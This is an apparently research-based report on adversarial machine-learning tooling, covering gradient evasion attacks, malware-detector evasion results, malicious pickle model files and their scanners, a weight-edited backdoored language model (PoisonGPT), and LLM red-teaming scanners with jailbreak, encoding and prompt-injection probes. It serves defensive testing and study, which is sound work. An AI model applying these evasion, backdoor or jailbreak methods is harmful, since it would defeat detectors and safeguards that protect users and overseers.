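Many of the attacks in these libraries use the same mathematics as training. During training, software calculates a loss, a number that is high when the model's answer is far from the correct label, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the input to increase the loss. To choose the change, the attacker uses the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each feature of the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, increases.

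The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, L is the loss and ∇ₓL is the gradient. The sign function reduces each number in the gradient to +1, −1 or 0, so every feature with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount, ε. The software then moves any impossible values, such as a pixel brighter than white, back into the valid range. The attack is quick because it needs only one gradient calculation.

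The gradient is only reliable close to the current input, so a single large step can go wrong. The repeated form takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient each time:

xₖ₊₁ = project(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

"Project" means that if a feature has moved more than ε from its original value, the software pulls it back to that limit. Researchers call the whole procedure the basic iterative method, or projected gradient descent when it also starts from random points near the original input.

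A linear spam filter is simple enough to attack by hand. It multiplies each feature of a message by a weight, adds the results and a fixed number called the bias, and labels the message spam if the total is positive. Suppose the weights are (2, −1, 0.5), the message's features are (1, 1, 2) and the bias is −1.5. The score is 2 − 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the filter labels the message spam. The attacker then lowers each feature that has a positive weight by 0.2 and raises the one that has a negative weight by 0.2.

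| Weight | Original feature | Changed feature | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | −0.1 |

The score falls by 0.7 to −0.2, and the message passes. The fall equals the step size times the sum of the weights' absolute values (0.2 × 3.5), so any step larger than about 0.143 would have been enough. Repeating the attack with smaller steps helps against neural networks, where the gradient's direction changes with the input, but it has no advantage here because a linear model's gradient has the same direction for every input.

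The sum also explains why models with many features are easy to fool. With 1,000 features and an average weight of 0.5 (ignoring signs), a step of 0.002 in each feature would lower the score by 1. An image may have hundreds of thousands of pixels, so changes too small for a person to notice can add up to a different label.

### Attacks that need only queries

An outsider usually can't calculate a gradient because they don't have the weights, but they can estimate one if the product reveals its scores. In the spam example, raising the first feature by 0.1 raises the score from 0.5 to 0.7, so its weight must be 2. Two more queries give the other weights. Real models take far more queries, but the idea is the same, which is why the scores in Proofpoint's email headers were so useful to attackers.

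Other attacks work even if the product returns only a label. The Boundary Attack, which the Foolbox team developed, starts from an input that the model already misclassifies and moves it gradually towards the original input, keeping each step only if the model still misclassifies the result. Rauber and colleagues report that it finds changes as small as those from the best gradient attacks. An attacker can also train a substitute model and attack that instead, as several of the first case studies describe.

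### From features to real messages and files

In the spam example, suppose the first feature is the number of times the word "free" appears, the second is the number of times the recipient has replied to this sender, and the third is the number of links. The calculated attack is impossible because nobody can write "free" 0.8 times, and a stranger can't easily create a history of replies. But a spammer could delete the word, which would lower the score by 2 and get the message through. A test with a step of 0.2 therefore includes changes that no attacker can make and leaves out an easy one that works. The test shows that the model relies heavily on one feature, but it doesn't measure how likely a real spam campaign is to succeed. A commercial filter may also check the sender's reputation or use a second model.

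Matilda Rhode, a security researcher at Airbus, raised this issue in Microsoft's announcement of its 2021 tool, saying it was vital to understand which attacks on features were feasible in practice.

Researchers partly solved the problem for malware. Demetrio and Biggio (2021) built *secml-malware*, an extension of SecML that changes only parts of a Windows program that do not affect how it runs. They tested it on MalConv, a neural network from published research that detected all the malicious files before they were altered. The table shows the share it still detected afterwards.

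| Change to the file | Full access to the model, 50 steps | Queries only, up to 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Edit part of an unused header | 28% | 42% |
| Enlarge that header and fill the space | 5% | 10% |
| Insert bytes before the first section | 80% | 65% |
| Add calculated bytes at the end | 45% | 100% |
| Add material from harmless programs at the end | Not tested | 12% |

The last method cut detection to 14 per cent within ten queries, while adding bytes found by trial and error had no effect. The method resembles the Cylance bypass, but Demetrio and Biggio credit every attack in their library to academic papers and do not cite the Cylance research. The figures are for a single model, MalConv, so they don't show how often such files would get past a complete antivirus product.

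### Counterfit

Will Pearce, co-author of the Proofpoint attack, later led red teaming for a machine learning security group at Microsoft. He had to test models that took text, images, audio and tables of numbers, and writing a new script for each attack took too long. He combined his scripts into one program, Counterfit, which Microsoft released as open source in May 2021.

Counterfit contained few attacks of its own. It provided a common set of commands for ART, which supplied attacks on images and tables, and TextAttack, a library of attacks on text. The first release included only evasion attacks.

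Counterfit's commands and vocabulary were modelled on Metasploit, a program that penetration testers (people hired to break into computer systems) already knew well. The tester picks a target, loads an attack, sets its options and runs it. Counterfit could also scan many models automatically and log every input and output, so a company could repeat the same tests after making changes.

*Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI*, a post on the security practitioner's blog Embrace the Red, describes an attack on a home-made model that decided whether a picture showed a husky. The author first used Counterfit to create template files for a new target, then wrote code to load the model and sample images and to return the model's scores. A photograph of a toy rabbit scored 0.02 for "husky". The author then loaded ART and chose HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only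 queries, and started it with one command, using the default settings.

The result came quickly, but the altered picture was heavily distorted and some of ART's other attacks crashed. Most of the effort went into connecting the model, so Counterfit had made it easier to choose an attack more than to prepare for one.

Pearce described Counterfit's limits in *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*, an episode of Microsoft's Security Unlocked podcast. The tool only helped people find out whether an attack worked; it did not protect a model against theft or anything else. It also did not keep a list of an organisation's models, and many organisations had no such list, so they might not know what to test. Pearce also found it hard to convince product teams that a weakness mattered, because making a model mistake a dog for a cat does not impress people the way stealing a database of personal details does.

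In December 2021 Microsoft added attacks that steal models or reveal information about their training data. It also added simple image changes such as blurring and cropping, which are closer to what the phishing attackers described earlier did. Microsoft's announcement of these additions, *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021), warned that relying too much on academic attack research oversimplified the problem, and that organisations had to secure the whole supply chain around a model.

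### Whether earlier attacks led to Counterfit

Pearce chose the name Counterfit because of the earlier Proofpoint attack. Programmers say they "fit" a model when they train it, so to "counterfit" one is to steal it. The code for the attack had been spread over about 15 files and was hard to reuse. Counterfit let him put such code in one place and run it again.

Microsoft also said its red team found it helpful to automate techniques from the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and replay them against Microsoft's own services. In the announcement, the company cited its 2020 survey as evidence that others needed such a tool.

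This is fairly good evidence that attacking a real product contributed to a tool, but the person who built the tool had carried out the attack himself, so he did not need a published case study to learn about it. Security Unlocked quotes him as saying that he wrote Counterfit because he needed it and did not originally plan to release it. The attack algorithms came from academic papers, and ART already included working code for many of them two years before the matrix appeared. The matrix probably helped Microsoft decide which techniques to test.

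Criminal attacks played little part. Pearce said that attackers were not yet paying much attention to machine learning and that Microsoft might be ahead of schedule. When asked for success stories from outside, he could not name any and described his team's own tests. In one, the team altered a digit on a receipt so that an expense system would read $20 as $30. Some expense systems send a receipt to a person when the model's confidence is low, for example below 90 per cent, so an attack would also have to keep the confidence high.

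### What remains in use

By February 2024 Microsoft was saying that Counterfit still had value for traditional machine learning but "did not meet our needs" for generative AI. Microsoft's red team now had to look for offensive or inaccurate content as well as security failures. Generative AI systems could also produce different outputs from the same input, and their designs varied much more. Microsoft released a new tool, PyRIT, for these systems.

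Counterfit has changed little since. Its code last changed in October 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects. In April 2026, the installation instructions on Microsoft's project page, *Counterfit*, still used Python 3.8, which stopped receiving security fixes in 2024.

ART has the clearest record of recent maintenance. IBM donated it to the Linux Foundation, and Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a code change in December 2025. According to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, the latest release as of June 2026 was version 1.20.1, from July 2025, and people or automated systems had downloaded ART about 27,700 times in 30 days. CleverHans is also still in use. Databricks, a data and AI company, included both in *BlackIce*, its 2025 bundle of testing tools, but had to install each in a separate environment because they depended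 on old software that conflicted with newer tools.

ART has kept up with at least some new designs for image models. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* lists support for recent versions of YOLO, a family of models that locate objects in pictures. A tester who has the model's weights can use the gradient attacks directly. Secml-malware suits malware detectors better than a general library does, because the altered file still has to run.

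Fraud models usually work on tables of numbers. IBM Research extended ART to such data because companies often store data this way, according to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. Counterfit includes a credit fraud model as a practice target. The difficulty is the same as in the spam example, since a fraudster can choose the amount and time of a purchase but not the cardholder's history. One ART attack limits how many features change, which is closer to what a fraudster can do, but the tester must still work out which features the fraudster controls.

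Reviewers consider these tools hard to use. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) draws on several earlier reviews and describes ART as comprehensive but hard to learn for anyone who wants to create their own tests. ART also depends on researchers adding their new attacks to it, and the same difficulty discourages them from doing so. The paper criticises Counterfit for a fixed configuration that adapts poorly to complex attacks. Lempinen and colleagues were introducing a rival framework, so they had a reason to stress these faults, but the husky test and Databricks' installation problems support the general complaint.

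ART itself has a security flaw. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-31229*, a component used to run ART in automated workflows loads model files without a setting that would block hidden code. An attacker who can supply the file can run commands on the computer doing the test. The flaw affects every version up to and including 1.20.1, the latest release as of June 2026.

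## 2021 to 2026: scanning model files for malicious code

The flaw in ART exists because loading a model can run a program hidden in its file. No respondent to Microsoft's 2020 survey ranked this kind of supply-chain attack first, but a scanner for such files appeared within five months of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix.

### Why loading a model can run code

Developers often save models in pickle, a format built into Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which a small interpreter inside Python carries out in order. *Never a dill moment* (2021), by the American security company Trail of Bits, explains that the interpreter keeps intermediate results in a stack, from which it always takes the most recent item first. When it reaches the stop instruction, the item on top of the stack is the loaded model.

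Most instructions do simple things, such as adding a number to a list. The main danger comes from two others. GLOBAL imports a function from any Python package on the computer, and REDUCE calls that function with arguments supplied by the file. Machine learning packages need these instructions to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use them to run commands. This simplified file runs a command and then loads a normal model:

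| Instruction in the file | What Python does | What a scanner does |
|---|---|---|
| Import `os.system` | Fetches a function that runs operating system commands | Notes the function's name |
| Add the text of a command | Puts the text on the stack | Notes the text |
| Call the function | Runs the command | Notes that the file would run it |
| Rebuild the weights | Rebuilds the model | Finds nothing to report |
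| Stop | Returns the model | Compares its notes with a list |

The user gets a working model and may notice nothing. Researchers have warned about this danger since 2011, as Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *PickleBall*, but pickle stayed popular because it is convenient and can save almost any Python object.

### Forbidden and permitted functions

Pickle has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, so a scanner can read a file's instructions from start to finish without running them. Deciding which functions to report is harder.

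One method is to check files against a list of forbidden functions, such as `os.system`, but this misses any dangerous function not on the list. Python has a huge number of packages, and many contain functions that can run code indirectly, so Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) considers a complete list impossible in practice. To demonstrate the problem, the company uploaded a malicious file to its own test page on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and the scanners there did not detect it.

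The other method is to list permitted functions and report everything else. Trail of Bits examined 3,000 pickle files from popular Hugging Face projects and found that most used the same few imports. It permitted only functions that could not run code, read or change parts of other objects, import anything further or load another pickle. A scanner that uses this method reports an attacker's obscure function even if the scanner's developers have never heard of it, but it also reports obscure functions used by honest developers.

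Some functions, such as `getattr`, don't fit well on either list. `getattr` fetches a named part of an object. An attacker can use it to reach something dangerous, but image models in the YOLO family use it to rebuild the part that detects objects. A scanner has to examine what the file does with the function to tell these uses apart.

### The first scanners

Trail of Bits released Fickling in March 2021. It translates a pickle file into readable Python and warns about suspicious calls. It can also insert code into a file, so testers can make their own malicious examples. Two months before the release, the company had reported its concerns to the maintainers of PyTorch, a popular framework that uses pickle by default. The maintainers said they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for checking that a model came from a trustworthy source.

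Hugging Face introduced its own scan in 2022. The company's *Pickle Scanning* describes an ordinary antivirus check and a second check that extracts the imports from each pickle file, displays them beside the file and highlights suspicious ones. Users can still download a file that has a warning. Hugging Face says it maintains its lists of imports on a best-effort basis and leaves the final judgement to users.

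Matthieu Maitre's picklescan, which Hugging Face later adopted, reports dangerous imports in a file, folder or online model. Its PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, uses a model called "totally-harmless-model" as its example. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, uploaded this model and published a video about the danger in 2022. An early version of the page cites the video, so the demonstration came before the tool and probably influenced it.

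Protect AI, a machine learning security company, released ModelScan in October 2023. The tool added support for two formats that can also carry code, used with the TensorFlow and Keras frameworks. *Announcing ModelScan* says picklescan heavily inspired the tool. It recommends scanning a model before loading it, after training it and before deploying it. It lists possible attacks, such as stealing cloud passwords, but does not cite an actual attack as the reason for the tool.

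### Formats that cannot carry code

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022. A safetensors file holds a model's weights and has no instructions for importing or calling functions, so loading it cannot run a hidden command as loading a pickle file can. Kellas and colleagues report that the format has passed independent security audits. However, it cannot save arbitrary Python objects, so the user's software must supply the rest of the model.

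In November 2022, PyTorch introduced a loader that refuses any function outside a short permitted list. It was optional at first and later became the default. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular Hugging Face projects that offered only pickle files and found that 219 of them (15 per cent) contained a model the loader would reject. The developers of flair, a language-processing package, had switched the loader off so that people could keep using their models. PickleBall, the researchers' own loader, generates a permitted list for each package from its source code. It loaded 201 of 252 harmless models, compared with 157 for PyTorch's loader, and both blocked all 84 malicious ones.

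Pickle use has declined more slowly than its critics hoped. In March 2025, about 45 per cent of Hugging Face projects with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3 per cent of popular projects created between July 2025 and June 2026. The lower figure suggests that new projects use pickle less, but the earlier figure includes older projects, and the two counts used different methods to identify pickle files. Developers of major language models now usually publish them in safer formats, but people who adapt those models sometimes add a pickle file containing their training settings, which brings back the risk of malicious code.

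The security of safer formats also depends on the software around them. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that the security start-up HiddenLayer demonstrated a way to use a malicious PyTorch model as the starting point for compromising safetensors models.

### Attacks on PyTorch and Hugging Face users

An attack on PyTorch users in December 2022 used a software package rather than a model file. PyTorch's daily test version depended on a package called torchtriton, which the project hosted itself. Somebody put a malicious package with the same name on PyPI, the public index of Python software, and the installer gave PyPI priority. PyTorch warned everyone who had used this installer to install the test version on Linux between 25 and 30 December. If a program imported the malicious package, it could collect login keys, system details and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder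 and send them to an outside server. PyTorch did not import the package by default.

The package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, according to Wiz (2022). PyTorch renamed the real package and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI so nobody could repeat the attack. A pickle scanner would not have helped, because there was no suspicious model to scan.

In February 2024 JFrog, which sells tools for managing and securing software, reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that ran unwanted code. Most seemed to be researchers' demonstrations, such as one that opened the calculator. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* focuses on a more worrying one, which connected the victim's computer to an outside server and let whoever ran the server run commands on it. The server's address belonged to a South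 Korean research network, so this model may also have been a researcher's work. JFrog connected a decoy computer to the server, but it received no commands before the connection ended a day later. Users did report harm from a similar model, which Hugging Face then blocked.

ReversingLabs, another security company, found two more malicious models in February 2025. CNCF's *nullifAI* says Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and that picklescan became able to detect threats in damaged pickle files, which can still run code. According to CyberScoop, a ReversingLabs analyst wrote that the models looked more like a test of a new method than an active attack.

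*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports the largest recent search. Ali and Case built ModelShield, which loads each model in a restricted process and records its requests to the operating system. It looks for 195 suspicious patterns, such as reading a file of login keys and then sending a similar amount of data to another computer. Among 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, it found 41 malicious ones, or about one in 2,600. It found none among 40,000 models on two other sites. By 19 August it had found another 105 on Hugging Face. Ali and Case classed only four of these 146 models as real-world malware. One of the four had 108 downloads in the three days before ModelShield detected it.

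### Which came first

The earliest tools came before the best-documented attacks. Fickling was released almost three years before JFrog's report, and ModelScan was also available before it. Hugging Face released safetensors three months before the PyTorch incident. The 2020 catalogue can't have prompted Fickling either, because none of its first eleven cases involved malicious code in a model file. The danger was already clear from how pickle worked and from years of demonstrations by security researchers.

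Published cases had more influence on later versions and on how companies presented their products. The clearest example is the 2025 repair to picklescan, which addressed a weakness that the two malicious models had exposed. JFrog cited its earlier findings as a reason for putting its own scanner on Hugging Face. Promptfoo also mentions JFrog's 100 models when presenting ModelAudit, an open-source scanner that covers more formats. Protect AI's commercial scanner has a more direct source of new attacks. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, it benefits from reports by people who look for flaws in return for rewards.

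### Detection rates and false alarms

Two teams tested several of these scanners in 2026. Ali and Case used the 336 models that Kellas and colleagues had collected. Qin and colleagues used 1,051 models, including the same 336, and counted 92 of them as malicious. Their percentages cover only the files that each scanner could read.

| Scanner | Malicious caught (Ali and Case) | False alarms (Ali and Case) | Malicious caught (Qin and colleagues) | False alarms (Qin and colleagues) |
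|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 89% | 6% | 92% | 5% |
| picklescan | 94% | 6% | 100% | 29% |
| Fickling | 2% | 100% | 99% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | 98% | 36% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ModelShield | 56% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DITTO | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 0.7% |

ModelScan looks good by both counts, but it failed to read about a fifth of the files in the second test. Picklescan's false alarm rate rose from 6 to 29 per cent, probably because the second sample contained many harmless files with unusual imports.

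The Fickling results are hard to reconcile with each other or with Trail of Bits' own test, in which the tool caught every malicious file and passed 99 per cent of safe ones. Ali and Case report that Fickling could not read PyTorch's packaging and crashed on some instructions. Qin and colleagues say its default list permits only a few basic Python functions. The permitted list for machine learning is a separate feature, so the independent tests may not have measured it. Trail of Bits' test was fairly easy because the company made the malicious examples by inserting code into ordinary files.

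ModelShield's 56 per cent depends partly on what counts as malicious. Of the 37 files it missed, 23 ran but did something harmless, such as printing a message. Another nine needed a Windows computer or software that was missing, four were broken, and one contained no malicious code. Qin and colleagues also found that last file harmless when they inspected it and ran it in isolation. A scanner that reads instructions can flag a harmless demonstration as malicious, whereas ModelShield flags only files that do damage when run. ModelShield can therefore also miss code that waits for a particular date or input.

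DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, follows a model file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to judge whether each suspicious function has a legitimate purpose. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fraction of a second for the older scanners. Its accuracy depends heavily on the language model. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An attacker might also try prompt injection, hiding text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted one simple attempt, which is weak evidence that it would resist others. The researchers also tested it on their own benchmark, which includes two attacks they designed.

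Older scanners missed some of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found on Hugging Face. ModelScan detected 29 per cent, picklescan 56 per cent, Fickling 80 per cent and ModelAudit 93 per cent. Many of the missed files used functions that were not on the scanners' forbidden lists or came in packaging that the scanners could not open. Because this comparison covered only models that ModelShield had caught, Ali and Case also ran the other scanners on 10,000 of the Hugging Face models and inspected everything they flagged. Only 8 of the 565 flagged models were malicious, and ModelShield had missed 3 of them.

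False alarms matter so much because malicious models are rare. If 8 files in 10,000 are malicious, a scanner with a 6 per cent false-alarm rate will flag about 600 harmless files and at most 8 malicious ones. Users may reasonably start to ignore the warnings. Qin and colleagues found that Hugging Face had marked about a third of 8,859 recent files "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious. On its *Third-party scanner* page about JFrog, Hugging Face acknowledges that code inside a model is often harmless and says JFrog designed its scanner to reduce false alarms.

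### Flaws in the scanners themselves

Scanners are software and can have bugs too. Sonatype, a software supply-chain company, disclosed four vulnerabilities in picklescan in 2025. JFrog found three more, each of which would have let an attacker get a malicious model past the scanner, and Maitre fixed those three. Qin and colleagues found another weakness in how scanners follow imports. Ali and Case tested four older scanners, and none caught all 29 published ways of hiding malicious code.

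A common reason scanners miss malicious code is that they interpret a file differently from the machine learning framework that loads it. A scanner may fail to scan a damaged file that PyTorch can still load, or miss part of an unusual package. DITTO reduces this risk by letting the framework's own software open the file, then intercepting the pickle instructions before they run. These scanner bugs can be reported and fixed in the usual way. At least two of Sonatype's findings have CVE identifiers, and users can protect themselves by updating picklescan.

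### Signatures and component inventories

A digital signature can show who published a model. The publisher signs a short fingerprint of the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file has not changed since. Hugging Face lets developers sign the changes they upload, but warns that a signature guarantees a file's origin and not its safety. Signing works better against impostors and tampering than against a malicious developer, who can sign a malicious model, and it works only if users know whose signature to expect.

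A software bill of materials lists the packages that a system contains, and a version for AI can also list models and training data. Such an inventory would have helped after the PyTorch incident, when companies needed to know quickly which computers had the test version, but it would not have shown that torchtriton was malicious. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* adds that neither inventories nor conventional code analysis is suited to finding backdoors in a model's weights.

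### Backdoors in the weights

Daniel Huynh and Jade Hardouin of Mithril Security, a French start-up, demonstrated the problem in 2023. They changed GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to the AI Incident Database, the page said that the model was for research and did not come from EleutherAI, but not that it gave false information. Hugging Face disabled the model after the pair revealed what they had done.

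Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, explain that they used a published method called Rank-One Model Editing. It changes one of the model's tables of weights, W, by adding a correction:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

Here u and v are lists of numbers, and uvᵀ is the table made by multiplying each number in u by each number in v. The method sets them so that the phrase "first man who landed on the moon" leads to "Yuri Gagarin" while answers about other subjects hardly change. On ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. ToxiGen was unlikely to reveal a false fact about the moon, but a buyer who relies on general tests could miss the edit for the same reason.

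A pickle scanner would find nothing wrong with this model, because the false fact is in the weights and loading them runs no extra code. Converting the file to safetensors would preserve the false fact. ModelShield runs models on made-up inputs and monitors their effects on the computer, but it does not check whether their answers are true.

This kind of tampering is easy to detect if the user has a trusted original. The two files have different fingerprints, and subtracting one set of weights from the other shows that only one table changed. The comparison is less useful for a model that someone has legitimately adapted, since further training may change most of the weights.

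Without an original, the user has to rely on the detection methods described earlier, which reconstruct a trigger or compare the model with known backdoored ones. Reconstructing a trigger would be hard with PoisonGPT, because it responds to an ordinary question rather than a fixed pattern. A company in 2026 can use these methods to look for particular kinds of tampering, but a negative result does not rule out other kinds.

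Huynh and Hardouin used their article to promote a planned tool, AICert, which would prove cryptographically that a particular model came from particular data and training code. This could reveal whether someone had edited the weights afterwards, but the proof would still be valid if the training data were already poisoned.

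## 2023 to 2026: scanners for language models

From 2023, developers built scanners that send text to a language model and examine its replies. Scanners for model files, by contrast, don't check whether a model's answers are safe or true. One of the earliest language model scanners was garak, now an NVIDIA project. piwheels' release list, *garak*, dates the tool's first version to 12 June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Microsoft's PyRIT followed in February 2024. Other well-known open-source tools are Promptfoo, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval.

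### Why language models needed new tools

The older attack libraries can make a pixel slightly brighter, but a word can't be adjusted in the same way. An attacker can also type anything into a chatbot. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) point out in *garak* that anyone with internet access and a decent command of a language is a potential attacker.

Whether an attack has worked also depends on the operator's policy for what the chatbot may say. A detailed account of a drug's side effects may be appropriate from a pharmacy's assistant but not from a children's homework helper. Derczynski and colleagues conclude that a model with no policy has no failures in the security sense, however unpleasant its output.

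Attackers can also spread an attack over a conversation, rephrasing a request after a refusal or approaching a forbidden subject through several messages that each look harmless. Providers update their models, sometimes from one day to the next, so a prompt that worked last week may stop working.

Before garak, people who tested language models had to use research code that often needed a lot of work to run on another model. Many learned their methods from Twitter and Discord. Derczynski and colleagues wanted garak to let security staff with no background in machine learning run the same attacks against any model.

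### One test from start to finish

Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on Nmap, a program that finds the services on a computer network by sending packets of data and analysing the responses. Most scanners for language models have the same four parts, though projects name them differently. The table shows how garak used them in a harmless test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model.

| Part | garak's name | In this test |
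|---|---|---|
| Attack source | Probe | A coded sentence and a request to decode it |
| Target | Generator | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Evaluator | Detector | A search for the decoded sentence in the reply |
| Report | Report and hit log | A record of each reply and a list of successful attacks |

The code was ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so "You" becomes "Lbh". The probe's prompt contained the encoded sentence "You other brothers can't deny", labelled as a secure system message, and an instruction to decode it. garak sent the prompt ten times, since replies vary. At least one reply contained the decoded sentence. The detector scored that reply 1, and garak saved the prompt and the reply in its hit log.

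An attacker could use the same trick to hide a forbidden instruction from a filter that recognises only ordinary English. But the result shows only that the model will read ROT13 when asked, which many users would find useful. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the project's main page, compares two OpenAI models on a set of such codes. ChatGPT failed far more tests than an older, weaker model, which was vulnerable to only two codes. The weaker model probably passed the other tests because it couldn't decode the text. A high failure rate can therefore reflect a model's ability as well as poor safeguards.

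The hit log for the full GPT-3.5 run had 11,426 entries, including ethnic slurs, computer code and a false claim that 7,253 is not a prime number. A total like this is hard to interpret until someone has read a sample of the entries and decided which kinds matter.

### How the evaluator decides

A few tests check the model's output against facts. Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malware. To test for this, garak prompts the model to write a program and fails it if any package the program uses is missing from a public index such as PyPI.

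Other detectors search for keywords. In one family of jailbreaks, called DAN ("do anything now"), the user tells the model to play a character that has no rules. garak's detector searches the reply for phrases such as "successfully jailbroken". A model could comply without using these phrases, or quote one while refusing. The test for malware is cruder. One prompt was a request for C++ code to read an encrypted password file, and the AnyCode detector recorded a hit because the reply contained code. Someone with programming experience would have to judge whether the code worked or could do harm.

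Garak detects toxic language with classifiers, smaller models trained to label text. Derczynski and colleagues warn that a detector's accuracy may have to be measured again for every target, because each model writes differently. Many tools now use another language model to judge the reply. This handles paraphrase better but introduces the judge's errors, which several studies have since measured.

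Random variation causes a separate problem. Suppose a prompt has a probability p of working each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 10 per cent, a single attempt will miss the weakness nine times out of ten. Five attempts, garak's default, will reveal it 41 per cent of the time, and ten attempts 65 per cent. A real attacker can often keep trying at almost no cost, so a weakness that appears in one reply out of ten is still serious.

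### Stored prompts, generated prompts and conversations

Most of garak's probes use stored prompts, which are quick to run and easy to repeat. Once the prompts are public, however, developers can train their models to refuse them, which improves scores even if a slightly different attack would still work. garak can vary its stored prompts by encoding, paraphrasing or translating them.

The scanner can also generate new attacks. For their first attack generator, Derczynski and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to imitate people whose attempts to provoke a chatbot had ended in a toxic reply. The trained model then held 20 conversations of five exchanges with each target. A classifier rated 26.7 per cent of replies as toxic for OPT, an older model from Meta, compared with 2.9 per cent for GPT-4 and 1.0 per cent for GPT-3.5. With so few conversations, the gap between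 GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could easily be chance. The training conversations were also well known by then, and the targets' developers may have used them to make their models safer.

Newer generators use much stronger models. In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2025) argue that most automated methods do not resemble the way ordinary users exploit a conversation. In their method, after each reply from the target, the attacking model writes down an observation, a thought and a strategy before composing its next message. The software keeps two records of the conversation so that the target sees only the messages and not the reasoning behind them. The scanner garak has included a version of this attack since release 0.15.0 (Cankurt, *Garak*). Its documentation recommends using different models as attacker, target and judge, because a model in more than one of these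 roles may miss successful attacks.

### PyRIT, Promptfoo, Giskard and CyberSecEval

PyRIT began as a set of components for experienced testers. A "converter" changes a prompt, for instance by encoding it. An "executor" runs the attack over one or more turns, and a "scorer" evaluates the result. The tester chooses the components and connects them in Python. Microsoft (2024) described using automation for its red team's routine tasks and for finding risky areas for people to examine more closely.

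Microsoft's *PyRIT* now also offers a command-line scanner and a graphical interface, according to the project's page. It can operate a web browser and type into a company's chat window as a customer would, which tests the company's filters and standing instructions as well as the model. Lempinen and colleagues criticise PyRIT for requiring a lot of prompt writing, producing no formal reports and having fairly low success rates with single messages. They take the last point from an earlier review, so it may not apply to the current version.

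Promptfoo, which OpenAI has since bought, generates attacks tailored to the application being tested. For a travel company's booking assistant, it might write requests for another passenger's itinerary. According to Augustus, a rival scanner, Promptfoo has 119 plugins and 36 strategies. A plugin covers a type of weakness, and a strategy is a way of delivering the attack, such as encoding it or spreading it over a conversation.

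Giskard also adapts its attacks to a description of the model and its requirements. Lempinen and colleagues report that users cannot configure test cases individually, which would inconvenience a company that wants to repeat one particular attack. In 2024 Derczynski and colleagues considered Giskard's set of attacks small and not focused on security, though they were comparing it with their own tool.

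CyberSecEval is narrower in purpose and uses fixed sets of prompts to test whether a model writes insecure code or helps create malware. This makes it useful for comparing models that programmers might use, but it is little help to a company whose chatbot answers questions about parcels.

| Tool | Source of attacks | Evaluator | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Mostly stored prompts, some generated | Keywords, classifiers, sometimes a language model | A broad first scan of a model |
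| PyRIT | Stored sets, converters, an attacking model | Scorers chosen by the tester | Custom attacks on whole applications |
| Promptfoo | Generated for the application | Mainly a language model, also fixed rules | Repeated tests during development |
| Giskard | Stored, and generated from a description | Mainly a language model, also fixed rules | Tests of a described application |
| CyberSecEval | Stored prompts | Code analysis rules, a language model | Comparing models that write code |

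At least two of the five projects were very active in late 2026. In early December, garak was at version 0.18.0, with more than 190 probes, and PyRIT was at version 1.2.1. The Apache 2.0 licence covers garak, and *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, gives PyRIT's licence as MIT. Both licences allow commercial use. The review dates PyRIT 1.0.0 to 24 July 2026 and counts about 80,000 PyRIT downloads in the 30 days to 30 September, roughly three times the figure for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox in June. Automated systems account for many downloads, so this is only a rough sign that interest has moved to language models.

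Promptfoo may be the most popular of the five. It had about 8,600 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub when *BlackIce* listed the tools in 2025, compared with 6,100 for garak and 2,900 for PyRIT. Some of garak's influence is indirect. NVIDIA's *garak* says many companies have built products on it.

### Scans on every release

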